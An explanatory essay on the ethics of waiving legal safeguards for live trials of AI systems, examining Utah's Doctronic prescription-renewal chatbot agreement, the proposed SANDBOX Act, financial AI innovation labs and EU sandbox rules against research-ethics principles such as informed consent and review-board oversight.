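# The ethics of exempting AI systems from safeguards during real-world trials

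## Safeguards, live trials and the basic rules of research on people

Several governments now waive laws that would otherwise forbid companies from testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems on the public. One such test began in Utah in January 2026. Suppose a woman there has run out of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. She goes to a website built by the company Doctronic, proves who she is and photographs her old pill bottle. An AI chatbot asks her what the drug is for, whether it is working, which side effects she has noticed, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. If her answers and pharmacy records raise no problem, the system renews the prescription for up to 90 days and sends it to her pharmacy.

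State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals, not chatbots, to prescribe, as ABC News reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Utah's licensing agency promised not to enforce the state's own restriction against Doctronic for twelve months so that its chatbot could renew prescriptions. The promise covers only this use. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the terms. In the opening phase, a physician approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. As evidence of safety accumulated, physicians were to review renewals after they had gone to the pharmacy, and later to review only a sample.

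A safeguard is a legal duty that protects people from a product or service, such as the licensing rule in this story, prior approval of a medical device, or a duty to obtain consent. An exemption is a decision that a named safeguard will not apply, or that the regulator will not enforce it, for a given test. A live trial is a time-limited test of an AI system in which its outputs affect real people. Running the chatbot on old patient files would not count, because its outputs would not affect anyone's treatment. Many live trials need no exemption. The hard cases are live trials run under an exemption, and their number is growing. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and Utah has since approved a trial in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

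### Research and practice

Medicine settled many of its rules for research on people decades ago. The usual American starting point is *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote and the US government published in 1979. It first separates research from practice. Practice is intended solely for the well-being of the individual patient and has a reasonable expectation of success. Research tests a hypothesis to produce "generalizable knowledge", meaning conclusions that hold beyond the people in the study. It usually follows a written protocol that states an objective and a procedure.

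A surgeon who tries something new on one patient, for that patient's sake, is still practicing medicine, because novelty doesn't make a procedure research. The commission did think that radically new procedures should soon be studied formally. Research and practice can also occur together, as they do when doctors evaluate a treatment by giving it to patients. The commission's rule was that an activity should be reviewed if any part of it is research.

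The distinction between medical care and research matters because they serve different people. A doctor is supposed to choose whatever is best for the patient. A researcher may want that too but also needs to answer a research question, so some of what participants undergo, such as an extra blood test or a randomly assigned treatment, is done to get that answer. Participants therefore take on some risk for the benefit of strangers, which is why research rules require more than ordinary medical ethics does.

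A live AI trial mixes practice with research. The woman in Utah wants her pills, and in its proposal to the state Doctronic promised shorter delays and a steadier supply of medicine. For her the service is practice, and the company's executives also regard their system as part of the practice of medicine. In the Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, however, state officials give the gathering of evidence as the main reason for such agreements. The state's licensing director and the head of the AI office called each agreement "a controlled test" in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board. The design also resembles a study. Patients enter in phases, physicians' decisions serve as the benchmark for the AI system's, and the findings go to the legislature.

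By the commission's test, Utah's trial contains an element of research, because the state wants to learn whether to change the licensing rule itself, including for patients who never took part, and that knowledge is meant to generalize. A defender of the practice view could reply that hospitals routinely measure their own work against benchmarks, usually without research review. That is a fair answer for a company that only wants to tune its product, but it fits Utah's broader aim less well.

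In a footnote to the Belmont Report, the commission declined to set policy for "social experimentation" because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research, and left the subject to a successor body. A trial of a licensing rule is arguably a social experiment, so the Belmont principles extend to live AI trials only by analogy. The analogy is closer for a prescribing chatbot than for an AI system that drafts contracts.

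### The Belmont principles

The Belmont commission named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

Under the principle of respect for persons, people who can deliberate about their own goals should make their own choices, and people less able to deliberate are entitled to protection. Withholding facts that someone needs for a considered judgment violates the principle, as does overruling them. The two requirements can conflict. The commission gives the example of prisoners, who should not lose the chance to volunteer for research, although prison life may pressure them into studies they would refuse outside.

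Beneficence, in the commission's sense, is an obligation to do no harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. But learning what is harmful requires research, which can expose people to that harm. The commission also considered the harm of not doing research, since research sometimes shows that an accepted practice is dangerous. Doctronic makes a similar argument. Its proposal cites a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of all but five of Utah's counties, and links the current way of handling refills to missed medication. If that is right, leaving the licensing rule in force also harms patients. A trial would have to establish how many are harmed and whether the chatbot would help them.

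Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, researchers drew their subjects largely from poor ward patients, while private patients received most of the improved care. In the Tuskegee study, researchers observed untreated syphilis in disadvantaged rural Black men and withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available. The commission therefore wanted reviewers to ask whether researchers had chosen a group for reasons related to the problem under study, or only because its members were easy to reach or manipulate. The same question applies to a live AI trial that recruits where doctors are scarce, although people there may also have the most to gain.

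The commission did not rank the principles and expected them to conflict. The principles help people argue about a hard case in the same terms, but they do not decide it.

### Informed consent

Informed consent is voluntary agreement to take part in research, given after the researchers have explained the relevant facts. The Belmont commission derived it from respect for persons and divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness.

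Under the heading of information, researchers should tell participants what they will do and why, which risks and benefits to expect, what the alternatives are if treatment is part of the study, and that they may ask questions and withdraw at any time. The commission rejected professional custom as the standard for how much detail to give, because research happens where no common understanding exists yet. It also found the test from malpractice law, what a reasonable patient would wish to know, too weak, because a volunteer takes on risks that her own care does not require and may want to know considerably more about them. It suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", someone who decides whether to help knowing that the procedure is unnecessary for her care and that perhaps nobody fully understands it. Researchers may not withhold information to save themselves inconvenience. They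 may leave something out only if the study could not work otherwise, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and they have an adequate plan for telling people afterwards.

Researchers are responsible for checking that people have understood what they are told, and this duty grows with the risk. A hurried or disorganized explanation can invalidate consent even if it includes every fact. The commission thought an oral or written test of comprehension was sometimes suitable. Consent must also be voluntary, which means free of coercion, defined by the commission as an overt threat of harm, and of undue influence, such as an excessive reward. Threatening to withdraw health services a person is entitled to would also invalidate their consent.

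The Utah agreement meets part of this standard. Doctronic must give users its name and contact details and tell them that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use their data and where they can complain. Users must acknowledge this notice before continuing. Under the company's proposal, patients will also consent to participate and can ask for a human physician at any point. But the agreement's list of disclosures omits the trial's risks and purpose, which a reasonable volunteer would want to know.

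### Review boards and the reach of the law

Consent is an imperfect safeguard because the person who explains the study usually wants it to go ahead. Research ethics therefore also requires a review board, an independent committee, to approve research on people before it starts. This committee is called an institutional review board in the US and a research ethics committee in Europe. Under the Common Rule, the main US regulation on the subject, a board must have at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one from outside the institution. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The current text is in *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

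A research review board can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and can suspend it later. Its members ask whether the researchers have cut the risks to those the study needs, and whether the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits and the knowledge to be gained. They also examine the choice of participants and the consent process. The Belmont commission wanted them to ask, too, whether the study needs human subjects at all, which is useful for AI because early questions can often be answered from old records. Utah's office has outside clinicians and members of the licensing boards examine a proposal's risks. This partly overlaps with a review board's work, but none of the four steps the office has published is approval by such a board.

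US law does not always require a review board's approval. The Common Rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to West Virginia University's summary, *45 CFR 46*. The rule also defines research narrowly, as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", according to Marshall University's comparison of the federal definitions. A company that pays for its own trial and wants only to improve its own product can fall outside the rule for both reasons. A university team that ran the same trial as research on a federal grant would generally need a board's approval, although the participants would face the same risks.

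Medical products are the main exception. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, separately defines research as essentially any experiment that combines a "test article", such as a drug or device, with human subjects. This definition includes privately funded experiments. Whether it covers a trial of a prescribing chatbot therefore depends largely on whether the chatbot is a medical device. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised that question about the acne trial and pointed out that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives would not tell a reporter whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

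An exemption therefore seldom removes research review from a private product test, because in many cases the law never required it. The licensing rule was what protected patients. Once a state suspends that rule, patients can still sue for harm, a right the Utah agreement preserves, but no research rule automatically takes its place to protect them before harm occurs.

European law depends less on who funds the research. The European Union's regulations on clinical trials of medicines (2014) and on medical devices (2017), which can include software, require ethical review of the clinical studies they govern, whether a company or a public body funds them. Outside those fields, national laws apply, and they vary. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a procedure for testing certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. A public authority must approve the plan and participants must as a rule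 give informed consent, but the act requires no ethical review beyond what other EU or national law requires.

### Three debates from medicine

People in medicine have had to decide several times when they may set aside their own safeguards, and three of those debates are closely relevant to live AI trials.

The problem of consent is most acute in emergency research. A patient in cardiac arrest cannot consent, and relatives may arrive too late. But without trials on such patients, doctors would go on using treatments that nobody has tested properly. Under strict conditions, regulators allow a consent waiver, which lets researchers proceed without prior informed consent. Critics still dispute whether those conditions are adequate.

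In expanded access, doctors give a patient an unapproved treatment outside a trial, mainly to treat the patient rather than to do research. Supporters argue that a seriously ill person with no good alternative may reasonably accept a risk that a regulator would not accept for everyone. Companies that offer AI care where doctors are scarce make a similar argument, though a late prescription refill is a different kind of need from a fatal illness.

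The debate over stopping rules, the criteria fixed in advance for halting a trial, is about how soon to stop. Early results can mislead by chance, so researchers who stop at the first alarming or encouraging figure may draw the wrong conclusion, but waiting for certainty may let more participants come to harm. In many clinical trials, independent experts review the interim results because the people running the trial have their own reasons to continue.

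Anyone who wants to justify exempting a live AI trial from safeguards has to explain who bears the risk, when the trial must stop, and how the people it affects are protected.

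## What an exemption removes, and the argument for granting one

Officials and companies use the word "exemption" for at least five arrangements, and people lose far more protection under some than under others. The arrangements range from the regulator suspending a rule to the regulator watching a company test its product with every rule still in force.

| Arrangement | What the company gains | What it still owes |
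|---|---|---|
| Waiver of a rule | The named rule does not apply to it during the test | Compliance with every other law and with the waiver's own conditions |
| Enforcement discretion | The regulator will not act on a breach of the named rule | The duty itself, which other agencies or private parties may still invoke |
| Relief from fines | No fine for a breach committed in good faith | Compliance, obedience to an order to stop, and damages to anyone it harms |
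| Permission to test before approval | It may use an unapproved product on people in a study | Usually prior review, consent, monitoring and reports, then full approval before sale |
| Supervised testing | Advice and early contact with the regulator | Everything it owed before |

In 2020, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration granted a waiver to Nuro, a company that makes delivery robots. It let Nuro build up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years without the outside mirrors and safety-glass windshield that federal standards require. These parts are of little use on a vehicle that carries only groceries. Nuro still had to meet the other standards that applied, and the agency could still order a recall.

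Under enforcement discretion, the company still breaks the rule, but the regulator has promised not to enforce it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic works this way. The difference from a waiver matters when someone gets hurt, because an injured person can often use the breach of a safety rule as evidence of fault. A waiver may take that argument away, while a promise of non-enforcement usually leaves it in place. The promise also binds only the regulator who made it. Companies therefore have reason to prefer a waiver to a promise, and the people at risk have reason to prefer the opposite.

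A milder form of exemption is relief from fines. Under the EU's AI Act, a company testing in a regulatory sandbox pays no administrative fine for breaching the act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The authority can still suspend the test, and the company is still liable for damage to others.

In medicine, products can usually be tested before they are approved. One American version of this permission is called the "investigational device exemption", although it consists largely of duties. A manufacturer may use an unapproved device in a clinical study, but if the device poses a significant risk, the FDA and a review board must both approve the study first. Participants must usually consent. Article 60 of the AI Act sets similar rules for some high-risk AI systems.

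The UK's medicines regulator opened its AI Airlock in 2024. In this regulatory sandbox, makers of AI medical devices work with the regulator on the evidence their products will need. The Airlock appears to relax no rules, since a device that takes part still needs ordinary approval before doctors can use it. A program can therefore be called a sandbox without granting a waiver, and the case for or against the Airlock is separate from the case for or against waivers.

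### The SANDBOX Act

The broadest American proposal is the *SANDBOX Act*, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in September 2025. It would let companies apply for a "temporary waiver or modification" of almost any federal agency's rules in order to test AI products or offer them to consumers for a limited time. The law firm Steptoe, in *A proposed framework for enforcement discretion could significantly advance deployment of AI*, describes the result as a government-wide program of enforcement discretion. Agencies could not prosecute or fine a company for breaching a waived rule, but the bill would also grant a true waiver, because the company would not need the license or authorization that the rule requires.

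Suppose a lender wants to use a credit model whose decisions nobody can fully explain. Federal rules require lenders to tell rejected applicants why, and the US Chamber of Commerce has asked the government to relax that duty, according to *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026). Under the bill, the lender would apply to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House's science office. It would have to be subject to US jurisdiction and have a US business, or plan to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. Its application would name each rule it wanted lifted, describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them, and explain why the benefits outweighed them. The benefits need not go to consumers, because the bill also counts the company's own efficiency, new jobs, wider economic opportunity and the development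 of AI.

The director would have 14 days to send the application to the agency responsible for the rule. The agency would then have 90 days to approve or refuse it in writing, and could ask for 30 more. If the agency missed the deadline, the director would presume that it had no objection, and could then go ahead. Supporters can fairly argue that without a deadline an agency could block any application by not responding. But presuming consent makes the public bear the consequences of delay, and understaffed agencies are the most likely to be late.

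If the agency refused an application, the company could appeal to the director, who would have 60 days to decide whether the company had answered the agency's concerns and could then approve the application. The director could also propose a waiver without a company's request. If the agency refused that proposal, the director could appeal the refusal and, as Kraus points out, rule on the appeal. Any company could then apply to use the waiver. The director's office, whose task under the bill is to encourage AI development, could therefore overrule the agency that knows the hazard.

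Waivers would last two years, and a company could renew four times, for ten years in all. The director would have to grant each renewal unless relevant information or circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its agreement. A company would have to report within 72 hours any incident that harmed a consumer's health and safety, caused economic damage or involved an unfair or deceptive practice. The director could revoke a waiver if the company breached its written agreement and did not fix the breach within 30 days, but the bill gives the director no general power to revoke one because of such harm. An agency could partly address this by asking for the agreement to include a condition under which the test must halt.

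The definitions narrow the protection further. A "health and safety risk" is one that is "likely to cause" bodily harm, death or a substantial effect on health. Read literally, this excludes a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. A "risk of economic damage" is one likely to cause "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which probably doesn't cover a wrongly refused mortgage.

The director could waive agency rules and guidance, including rules that Congress ordered agencies to write, but not federal statutes or state laws. The lender in the example could be exempted from the agency's rule on explaining refusals, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal statute, would still entitle rejected applicants to a statement of reasons. The bill also could not have authorized Utah's trial, because the licensing rule there is state law. Consumers would keep any existing right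 to sue for actual damages or for a court order, and companies could still be prosecuted for any offense the waiver did not expressly name.

Nothing in the SANDBOX Act protects the rules on research with human subjects. The Common Rule is an agency regulation, so under the bill's definition a company could apparently ask to have it waived. The bill requires public notice instead of consent, and nobody would have to check that users had read the notice. Companies would have to state, on a website or by similar means, that the product is being tested and may not work as intended, what risks the agency identified, and how to complain.

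Each spring the director would also send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal in light of the program. Congress could adopt the list by simple majorities under a fast procedure that, as Kraus explains, prevents a filibuster. A temporary waiver could therefore lead to the removal of a safeguard for everyone.

The bill has made no visible progress. The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day he introduced it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2750*. By mid-2026 it had no cosponsors, and AIP's page on the *SANDBOX Act* listed no further action. It will lapse when Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

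### AI Innovation Labs and the European recommendation

A narrower scheme for finance has come closer to a vote. In July 2026 Senate Republicans released a new text of the *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (CLARITY Act), a cryptocurrency bill. It included a provision on "AI innovation labs", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). The provision, section 10509, would let financial companies test AI under lighter rules. Supporters argue that it would give companies flexibility while regulators assessed the risks, according to JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026).

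Senator Mike Rounds had proposed labs of the same name a year earlier in a separate bill, the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025). Its terms show how such a lab could work, although the later clause may differ. A company already under a financial regulator would name the regulation it wanted waived or modified and propose another way to comply, an end date, and limits on the project's size and growth. The regulator would have to approve if the company showed that its proposal more likely than not met the bill's standards, which include serving the public interest, widening access or protecting consumers. The regulator would have 120 days to decide and could take 120 more. If it still had not decided, the proposal would be approved automatically, which is a stronger rule than the presumption in the SANDBOX Act.

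Opponents focused their criticism on the clause in the CLARITY Act. In the letter *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (Americans for Financial Reform, 2026), 78 civil rights, labor and consumer organizations warned that companies could deploy AI "without regulatory supervision, oversight, or enforcement". The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, added that lenders might make decisions without telling applicants why or considering possible discrimination. The letter's phrase overstates what the Rounds bill would allow. Under that bill, regulators could still act against fraud and unsafe practices, enforce the substitute method of compliance, and ask a court to stop a project that put consumers in immediate danger. The organizations have a stronger case that the threshold for approval is low. They also fear that people harmed would have little redress, and the Rounds bill, unlike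 the SANDBOX Act, has no clause preserving consumers' right to sue.

The CLARITY Act stalled on September 15, 2026, when the Senate voted 49 to 50 on a motion that needed 60 votes, with all Democrats and four Republicans opposed (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). Opponents of the labs had lobbied against that vote (CDT, *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI*, 2026). But senators were voting on whether to take up the whole bill (EconoTimes, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*), and most of the argument was about cryptocurrency, so the result is little evidence of how much support the labs have. In mid-November the bill's backers still hoped to pass it before the new Congress (Daodu, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*,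 2026).

European governments have chosen a looser approach. On December 4, 2026, the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers meet, announced agreement on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields, including AI. National schemes may offer temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The Council asks governments to set clear conditions for taking part, such as who is eligible, what participants are liable for and how a product will reach the market afterwards. It also asks for procedures to suspend or end experiments that fail or could cause harm.

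The "participants" in this recommendation are companies. In research ethics, a participant is the person researchers test something on, so readers of both literatures can easily mistake a rule that protects companies for one that protects patients.

The European Commission's September recommendation waives nothing by itself, because it does not bind member states. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), the legal scholar Nikita Divissenko nevertheless interprets it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from below. If national experiments keep showing that a requirement is unnecessary, pressure to drop it will grow, which is also the idea behind Cruz's annual list. A Dutch government briefing in 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026) notes that the Commission prepared no impact assessment for the proposal. That is normal for non-binding advice, but it means the case for exemptions rests more on argument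 than on measured results from earlier sandboxes.

### The argument for exemptions

Cruz's own public case leans on competition with China. If China leads in AI, he argued in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, the world risks an order "built on surveillance and coercion". That might be a reason to want more AI in general. It cannot show that a particular company should escape a particular rule. For that, a supporter needs something like the following premises:

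1. A rule blocks a useful AI system.
2. The evidence needed to judge the system can come only from live use.
3. The proposed trial will produce that evidence.
4. The risk is proportionate to the expected benefit.
5. The alternatives to an exemption are worse.

The case for an exemption is only as good as its weakest premise, and the disputes over the American bills concern all five.

### Rules that block useful systems

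Business groups have given the White House many examples. Kraus reports that the Foundation for American Innovation pointed to transport regulations that assume a human operator, and that Business Roundtable asked the Federal Reserve to exclude generative AI from its 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models.

However, a rule may block a system because the system cannot provide what the rule is meant to secure. Someone refused a loan needs to know why in order to correct a mistake or detect discrimination, so a model that cannot give the reasons has a real defect. Financial companies also use a lot of AI lawfully. Americans for Financial Reform and its allies list customer service, underwriting, trading and risk management.

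A supporter can reply by pointing to Nuro's mirrors. Lawmakers often protect people by prescribing a method, and the method can become pointless while its purpose remains. A driver needs mirrors to see behind the vehicle, but a robot can use cameras. The premise is sound when the company can serve the rule's purpose another way, and weak when it wants to be exempt from the purpose too. The Rounds bill includes a version of this test because it calls for an alternative method of compliance. The SANDBOX Act calls on companies only to reduce the risks, and Kraus criticizes it for not encouraging Congress to adapt old rules rather than revoke them. He observes that self-driving cars arguably need new standards rather than none.

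### Evidence from live use

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, has explained the reasoning behind the second premise more fully than any legislator. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience operating it to readily assess its benefits and risks. Forecasts are of limited help because many effects depend on how people and institutions change their behavior once the technology arrives. A society that adopts such a technology is therefore running an experiment, whether or not anyone has designed one. Van de Poel proposes running it deliberately, under ethical conditions adapted from research on human subjects.

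Van de Poel sets out sixteen conditions. Some limit harm by asking the organizers to contain risks as far as is reasonable, monitor them, scale up gradually, avoid becoming locked in to the technology, and be able and willing to stop. Others concern benefit and fairness, including a reasonable expectation of social benefit, extra protection for vulnerable people, and compensation for irreversible harm. He also asks that the people affected be informed, have some influence over the experiment and be able to withdraw from it, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it. He does not insist on individual informed consent, because one person's refusal could then veto a technology that affects a whole city.

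His framework supports live trials only under certain conditions. The first is that no other reasonable means of gaining the knowledge exists, and with AI there often is one. Besides testing a system on old records, developers can run it alongside a professional and record its decisions without acting on them, which would reveal many dangerous errors before anyone was exposed to them. A company that has skipped these steps cannot honestly say it needs a trial on the public to gain that knowledge.

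Still, silent running cannot detect effects that appear only when the system's outputs are used. Patients may describe their symptoms differently to a chatbot than to a nurse. A doctor who reviews hundreds of correct outputs may stop looking closely. Applicants may learn which answers get a loan approved. The premise therefore holds for questions about behavior and scale, but only after the simpler tests are done.

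The SANDBOX Act meets van de Poel's conditions reasonably well on informing the public and reporting incidents. It does worse on containment, because it allows products "on a limited basis" but doesn't cap the number of users, and its waivers can run for ten years, which makes lock-in more likely. A defender could say that agencies would write tighter terms into each agreement. Van de Poel's conditions also leave much to regulators' judgment, since they use words such as "reasonable" and "fair" without setting a limit on injuries.

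### Whether the trial will produce the evidence

Letting a company sell an unapproved product for two years produces experience with it, but that alone is not enough for a regulator to judge whether a rule is still needed. The regulator must also know what would have happened under the rule, which usually requires a comparison group, outcomes chosen in advance and someone other than the seller to count them.

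The SANDBOX Act requires none of these. Companies would report on themselves 40 days after the start, shortly after the halfway mark and before the waiver ran out. They would describe incidents, unexpected risks and benefits, and give the number of consumers where applicable. The bill's statement of purpose lists products, economic opportunities, jobs and innovation, but not learning whether the waived rule protects anyone. Under the Rounds bill, annual reports to Congress could not name the companies, so outsiders would struggle to check the findings.

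A supporter can reply that agencies may demand better data as a condition of each waiver, and that even weak data is more than regulators get when a rule forbids the product entirely. Weak data such as incident reports would probably expose a system that regularly made gross errors. But smaller harms, such as a modest rise in wrongful refusals among one group of borrowers, could easily go unnoticed without a comparison.

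The public may not welcome a comparison, however. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a safety checklist when they insert catheters. Some participants read that the director printed the steps on the doctors' badges, and others that the director hung them on a poster. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to badge or poster for a year and would then adopt whichever led to better survival. Participants rated the decision on a five-point scale from very inappropriate to very appropriate.

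People tended to rate an experiment comparing two policies as less appropriate than imposing either policy on everyone without a test. Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across nine domains, including the design of autonomous vehicles, and it was no weaker among professionals in the relevant fields or people with more education. Some people thought an experiment needed consent although a universal policy did not, and some thought experts should already know the answer, but neither belief explained the whole effect.

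Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn challenged this interpretation. Suppose half the participants rate the badge 5 and the poster 1, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy averages 3. If everybody judges the experiment by the policy they like less, the experiment averages 1, even though nobody objects to experimenting as such. Their own studies of corporate experiments, reported in *Critical Condition* (2020), found that people disliked an experiment no more than its worst component.

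In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare* (2020), Patrick Heck, Meyer and colleagues separated the two explanations by asking each participant to rate both policies and the experiment. Across five preregistered studies with 1,955 participants, many people disapproved of the experiment even though they approved of both policies, which the averaging account cannot explain. However, Nina Mazar, Christian Elbaek and Panagiotis Mitkidis reported in 2023 that the aversion did not appear to generalize. The findings suggest that some people object to comparison itself in some settings, but they don't justify assuming the same reaction to every trial.

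Supporters of exemptions can learn from this work that a company may face less protest for quietly rolling out a new system to everyone than for testing it carefully on half its customers, although testing treats the public better. Regulators should not reward the untested rollout. But the findings do not show that critics of exemptions are irrational. In the hospital scenario, both options were lawful and most people found each of them acceptable. An exempted AI trial compares existing practice with something the law currently forbids, so a person who objects to the forbidden option can consistently object to the trial.

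### Proportionate risk

If an AI system causes serious injury once in every 10,000 uses, a trial with 1,000 uses has about a 90 percent chance of ending without a single case. Over a million uses, the same system would injure about a hundred people. Keeping a trial small exposes fewer people to the danger but may also prevent the trial from revealing it. A regulator therefore cannot judge whether the risk is proportionate from a pilot without injuries alone.

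The sensible response is to expand in steps, limit the early stages to harms that people can recover from, and decide beforehand what evidence each stage must produce. Van de Poel's condition on gradual scaling is similar, and the Rounds bill at least requires companies to propose limits on size and growth. The premise is therefore easier to defend for refilling a prescription for a familiar drug than for a system whose rare failures kill people.

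Adding up risks and benefits also hides who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. Americans for Financial Reform and the other signatories object that customers would carry the risk while financial institutions took the reward. Supporters answer that customers would also gain, through cheaper credit or quicker service, and in some trials they surely would. But the SANDBOX Act's list of benefits would let an agency weigh a company's efficiency gains against a consumer's injury. No research review board would accept a sponsor's profit as a reason to expose participants to harm, and it is hard to see why the standard should be lower outside a laboratory.

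### The alternatives

Refusing an exemption also harms people. If an AI tool would catch strokes earlier, an example of the kind Cruz uses, every month of delay harms some patients, who never learn that a rule was responsible. Kraus, who is otherwise cautious about the bill, accepts that when regulation slows innovation "real people bear real costs". People in urgent need have a further argument, familiar from the medical debate over unproven treatments.

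Critics reply that supporters are comparing the exemption with doing nothing, when regulators have other choices. An agency could amend the rule after public consultation, or the company could keep a professional in charge of each decision until the evidence improves. On the first suggestion, supporters reasonably answer that permanent amendment is slow and changes the law for everyone before anybody has tried the new arrangement, whereas an exemption is limited and can end. That answer depends on the exemption being temporary, so it fits a one-year trial with a fixed number of users much better than a waiver that a company can renew for a decade.

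The weaker arrangements are alternatives to a full waiver. A company that mainly fears being fined for an honest mistake needs relief from fines. One that wants to try an unapproved device on patients can ask for permission to run a study, with consent and a review board. One that does not know what evidence the regulator expects can find out through supervised testing. To justify a full waiver, a company would have to show why none of these would be enough, and neither American bill requires it to do so.

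## The Utah prescription trial

The contract determines how much protection patients lost under Utah's promise of non-enforcement. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, its Division of Professional Licensing and the company signed it on October 23 and 24, 2025. The AI office says it cannot grant such an agreement alone, so the licensing division had to agree not to enforce its own rules.

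### What the state agreed not to enforce

Schedule A of the contract protects both the company and the clinicians who work for it.

| Rules the state will not enforce | Against whom | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The ban on practicing without a license | Doctronic | Only for renewing prescriptions, and only while it keeps to the contract |
| Penalties under the telehealth rules | Doctronic | The chatbot must meet a modified list of a telehealth provider's duties |
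| Rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct | Clinicians whom Doctronic employs or hires | Only for serving as the named prescriber of an AI renewal, without direct contact with the patient or another provider |

The modified telehealth duties are relaxed more than the table shows. The state treats the chatbot as having taken a proper medical history if it follows the steps in Doctronic's proposal. The chatbot also need not produce the medical record that a human telehealth provider must keep and make available to each patient. An injured patient might need such a record to prove what she told the chatbot. Doctronic promised to log every decision the system makes, which would help an investigator, but the contract does not entitle the patient to see the log.

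The contract protects clinicians because a human's name can still appear on the prescription. A doctor who allowed her name on prescriptions she had never reviewed would ordinarily risk discipline, but the licensing division has agreed not to discipline her for that alone. This protection matters little while a physician reads every case, but much more once the named prescriber may never have looked at the case.

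The promise covers only Utah residents with a verified prescription for a drug on an agreed list of about 190. Doctronic may not start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. Its other services, including ordinary video visits with doctors, are not exempt.

### What stayed in force

Every law that the contract does not expressly waive or modify still applies, including all privacy, data-security and disclosure law. Doctronic must protect patients' data as if it were a government agency. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising, even after removing names. It must also obtain any federal permits itself.

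Each month Doctronic must send the AI office a random sample of cases and report how many renewals its system accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm from a renewal that it "becomes aware" of, but the contract doesn't require it to follow up with patients. If a patient faints on a wrongly renewed blood-pressure drug and goes to an emergency room where the staff don't know of Doctronic, the company may never learn of it.

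The contract preserves the right of patients and third parties to sue, but it did not stop Doctronic from limiting remedies in its terms of service. In a May memo, the Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) objected to a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The same section capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the price given in Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the cap would nearly always have been $200. A court might have refused to enforce these terms against an injured patient, but they could have discouraged her from suing. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for AI renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the medical board, lists changes to the terms among the trial's improvements.

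Doctronic must also hold the AI office and the licensing division harmless, so it bears the cost of claims arising from its work under the exemption. It is fair that the company pays rather than the taxpayer. But the clause leaves the two agencies that chose to run the trial with little financial stake in its safety, and the contract sets up no compensation fund in case the company cannot pay.

The AI office and Doctronic can each end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company's protection ends once either notifies the other. This is safer for patients than the SANDBOX Act's narrower power to revoke a waiver, but the contract gives officials little guidance on when they should end the agreement.

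### Three phases and no pass mark

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, reduces the physicians' role in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, when the patient may already have the pills. From then on, they review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. They also analyze, every quarter, the cases the system passed to a human and, once a year, the system's overall performance.

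According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and Nonalgorithmic gives a similar description. The signed contract instead counts the first 250 patients in total, unless the AI office's director has approved a change in writing.

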